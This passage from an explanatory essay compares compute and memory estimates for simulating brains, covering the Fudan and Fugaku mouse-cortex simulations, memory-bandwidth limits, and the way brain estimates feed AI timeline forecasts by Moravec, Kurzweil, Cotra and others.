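The agreement about memory suggests that the models are the same size and differ in how often they update. The caption allows 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s per neuron. For 70 million neurons, that makes 2e13 to 3e14 FLOP/s, which matches its total but leaves very little for updating thousands of synapses on each neuron at every time step. The website's total matches a program that does update them all. It gives about 500 million synapses per cubic millimetre and a brain of 420 to 460 cubic millimetres, or roughly 2.2e11 synapses. Updating each of them every 0.1 milliseconds, the usual interval in the report,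 takes

2.2e11 × 10,000 = 2.2e15 updates per second

At two to five operations per update, the total is about 4 to 11 petaFLOP/s. The most likely explanation is therefore that the caption's figure includes synapse updates only when spikes arrive, while the website's includes them at every step. According to the report, switching to event-driven synapses saves a couple of orders of magnitude.

The website's estimate for a human brain is about 10 exaFLOP/s (1e19 FLOP/s) and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. The caption's figure per neuron, multiplied by 86 billion neurons, comes to only 3e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s. Estimates from the same project, for the same species and kinds of neuron, therefore differ by a factor of 30 or more.

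### The largest simulations

Which brain simulation is largest depends on the feature being counted. The human-scale simulation from Fudan University has the most neurons, modeled as simple spiking units on 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs). Schons reports that it simulated about five minutes of biological time at 1/120 of real speed, so the run took about ten hours.

A much smaller simulation is ahead in biological detail. In November 2025, the Allen Institute announced a simulation of a whole mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, with almost 10 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. It called the simulation one of the largest and most detailed biophysically realistic models of an animal's brain. According to ICT&health's *Supercomputing brings neuroscience into a new era*, Fugaku has 158,976 processing nodes and performs over 400 quadrillion operations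 a second (4e17), or about 40 billion for each simulated neuron. Running a human brain's 86 billion neurons at the same rate per neuron would take about 8,600 times Fugaku's computing power.

The mouse model has about 2,600 synapses per neuron, compared with 600 in the human-scale simulation, but the human-scale simulation has about 2,000 times as many synapses in total. The human-scale simulation is the better match if the definition requires brain-like numbers, and the mouse model is the better match if it requires neuron-like units. Neither has the measured wiring of an individual brain.

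The network planned for JUPITER would again use simple units, with about 5,000 connections per neuron. Neuromorphic hardware has fewer connections per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues report that Intel's Hala Point holds 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, which works out to about 110 synapses per neuron.

### Why memory and data transfer are the limit

These machines run out of memory long before they run out of arithmetic capacity. A GPU of the kind that AI companies have used since 2023 can perform roughly 1e15 operations a second, hold 80 gigabytes, and read 4 terabytes a second from its memory. In this example, a brain simulation has 1e14 synapses, each of which takes up 8 bytes (for its target and its weight) and receives one spike a second.

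- The arithmetic takes 1e14 operations a second, a tenth of one processor's capacity.
- Reading the synapses takes 8e14 bytes a second, which needs 200 processors.
- Storing them takes 8e14 bytes, which needs 10,000 processors.

The machine needs 10,000 processors to hold the model, but each is idle nearly all the time. Schons estimates that the simplest simulations would need about 20 GPUs for a mouse and 20,000 for a human, which makes sense if memory determines the number of GPUs. Twenty GPUs with 80 gigabytes each hold 1.6 terabytes, in the middle of the memory range for a mouse.

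When a simulated brain is split among thousands of processors, a neuron's spike may have to reach synapses stored on many other processors. It has to arrive in time for the steps in which it takes effect. A simulation that advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds must complete 10,000 steps per second to run in real time, so even a tiny delay in each exchange slows the whole simulation. Adding processors provides more memory, but the simulation then has to wait for data to cross more links.

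Artificial networks are less affected by this because they reuse the data they read. A company running a language model can fetch a weight once and apply it to many users' requests at once. A brain simulation fetches a synapse, performs an addition, and probably won't need that synapse again for a second.

Memory and data transfer have fallen further behind processing speed. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak processor speed has grown about threefold every two years, compared with 1.6-fold for memory bandwidth and 1.4-fold for bandwidth between chips. The supercomputer El Capitan performs about 42,400 times as many operations a second as Japan's Earth Simulator did in 2004, but has only 540 times as much memory.

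Counting events instead of time steps changes the mouse estimate by a factor of 50 to 100 in FLOP/s but leaves its memory requirement at 1 to 2 terabytes, because a silent synapse takes up as much memory as an active one. Requiring a particular person's wiring, which adds no arithmetic in the table, may therefore do more than any other single feature to determine what machine a simulation needs.

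### Brain estimates in AI forecasts

The classic way to turn a brain estimate into a forecast is to plot computer speed as a rising line and the estimate for the brain as a flat one, then see when they cross. The height of the flat line depends on how brain-like the simulation must be. If computer speed triples every two years, raising the estimate a thousandfold delays the crossing by about 13 years, and going from the bottom to the top of Carlsmith's range, 1e13 to 1e17, delays it by about 17 years.

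The roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate requires almost no likeness to the brain, because the program replacing the retina only has to do the same job. In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), he estimated that a computer would need about 1 billion instructions a second to match the retina's detection of edges and motion. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he put the whole brain at 1e14 instructions a second and expected cheap computers to reach that in the 2020s. This scaling assumes that the rest of the brain does as much useful computing for its size as the retina.

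In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil gave two figures for different purposes. He used 1e16 calculations a second for matching the function of the brain's regions. He thought that copying a particular person would require a model to reproduce the behaviour of individual synapses, so he multiplied 1e16 synaptic transactions a second by 1,000 calculations each to get 1e19 calculations a second. People often quote only one of these figures.

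A computer that is fast enough still needs software. Carlsmith notes that Moravec and Kurzweil both recognised this. Moravec argued that computing power was "the pacing factor for AI", and Kurzweil devoted a chapter to how people would get the software. Machine learning makes the gap between having the hardware and having the software easier to estimate, since training turns computing power and data into software that nobody knows how to write.

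In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, estimated when it would become affordable to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Starting from Carlsmith's work, she used a central figure of about 1e15 FLOP/s for the brain and guessed that the AI system would need about ten times as much to run. She then considered several ways to estimate how much computation its training would take.

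One of these multiplies the brain's computing power by the time a person takes to grow up. A human reaches the age of about 32 in a billion seconds, so

1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 seconds = 1e24 FLOP

One estimate in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 AI forecast counts the computation in the nervous systems of all our ancestors over the course of evolution, about 1e41 FLOP. She gave most weight to intermediate estimates, based on how much data artificial networks of a given size need. Her median date for transformative AI was around 2050, which she moved to about 2040 in 2022.

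Cotra assumed that an AI system would use about as much computing power as the brain, give or take a few factors of ten, but she didn't require it to have spikes, neurons or a connectome. The definition behind the brain estimate still affects her forecast, often more strongly than it would affect a forecast based on speed alone. If a larger network also needs proportionally more training data, a model a thousand times larger takes a million times as much computation to train. If Cotra had started from Sandberg and Bostrom's 1e18 for a spiking network, she would have got a much later date, even with the same facts about AI.

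### Why AI doesn't have to be brain-like

Forecasters can object to any brain-likeness requirement on the obvious ground that employers, governments and users care about what an AI system does. Aeroplanes fly without feathers or flapping wings, so an engineer in 1900 who estimated the cost of artificial muscles would have learned little about when people would fly. Carlsmith accepts this objection and thinks existing AI systems are better evidence than synapse counts of how much computing power the first systems with human abilities will use.

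Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, went further in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that we can learn almost nothing about how much one needs from how much the other needs. He drew an analogy with energy use: the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. He also objected that better algorithms keep changing how much computation a task requires, and that nobody can forecast the important ones by extending a trend. In his view, adding detail to such a forecast doesn't fix it, because its starting point is irrelevant.

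Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy replied that Cotra's framework is better for setting bounds on the date than for picking a specific one. On this reading, the brain is an example of a system with human abilities, and its computing power indicates how much would be enough if people could find a design as good. Yudkowsky's energy comparison doesn't refute this, because 20 watts would also be a sensible bound on the power that such a design needs. Today's computers need far more because they aren't built like brains, which shows how much the bound depends on finding a design as good.

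Requiring brain-likeness may still be useful because a compute estimate for a brain-like model describes a type of system that at least one search process has reached. Evolution produced the brain's design without understanding anything, and researchers can try to compare their own search with evolution's. By contrast, nobody knows whether people could find a super-efficient algorithm.

That argument supports a brain-like model less firmly than it first seems to. Evolution produced living cells, and it doesn't follow that a network of leaky integrate-and-fire units on a GPU can do what they do. Carlsmith says that the connection between what evolution found and any specific model of the brain is often unclear. A model that leaves out more needs less computing power, but evolution's success is then weaker evidence that it works. Evolution's search also took hundreds of millions of years and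 an enormous number of animals, so even if people could find a working model in principle, they might not find it this century.

The AI systems of 2026 are good evidence that likeness isn't necessary for a wide range of human abilities. Language models fail all four feature tests, yet they outdo most people at many cognitive tasks. The computing power they need to run isn't extreme either. For each token (a word or part of one), a language model performs about two operations for every parameter it uses. A model that uses 100 billion parameters and produces 100 tokens a second therefore needs about

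2 × 1e11 × 100 = 2e13 FLOP/s

plus some extra for long texts. That is near the bottom of Carlsmith's range and a thirtieth of the 6e14 for a model with the four brain-like features. The comparison is rough, because a language model doesn't control a body, and the speed of 100 tokens a second is only an example. But for the tasks these models do well, it suggests that a brain-like method isn't the cheapest.

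Hardware passed these estimates of the brain's computing power some time ago. Zanichelli and colleagues put the theoretical capacity of xAI's Colossus cluster, when it had 100,000 H100 processors, at over 100 exaFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. That is about 1e15 FLOP/s per processor, which matches Carlsmith's median for a brain-like model, and the cluster's total is ten times the 10 exaFLOP/s given on the emulation project's website. AI systems got their human-like abilities from training, not from processors reaching 1e15 FLOP/s. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2e25 FLOP. That is 20 times the figure Cotra got from a human childhood, yet GPT-4 still couldn't do everything an adult can.

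Moravec's date nevertheless looks better than his critics might have expected. He predicted that cheap machines would have enough power in the 2020s, which is when AI systems began to match people at a wide range of tasks. This is some evidence for his claim that computing power sets the pace of AI progress. It is much weaker evidence for his estimate of the brain's computing power, because his argument left out training, and a forecaster who started from a figure ten times higher would have predicted a date only about four years later.

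A forecast of brain emulation, unlike a forecast of AI, must keep the likeness requirement because likeness is the goal. If processor speed keeps tripling every two years, moving from the four-feature model's 6e14 FLOP/s to the 1e24 of a model with detailed dendrites adds almost 39 years. But computing power may not determine the date. Schons, who expects the first human emulation within decades, regards the shortage of measurements for setting each neuron's parameters as the central problem. A computer from the 1980s could already run a few thousand simple neurons, more than enough for the worm's 302, but no one has convincingly emulated the worm yet.
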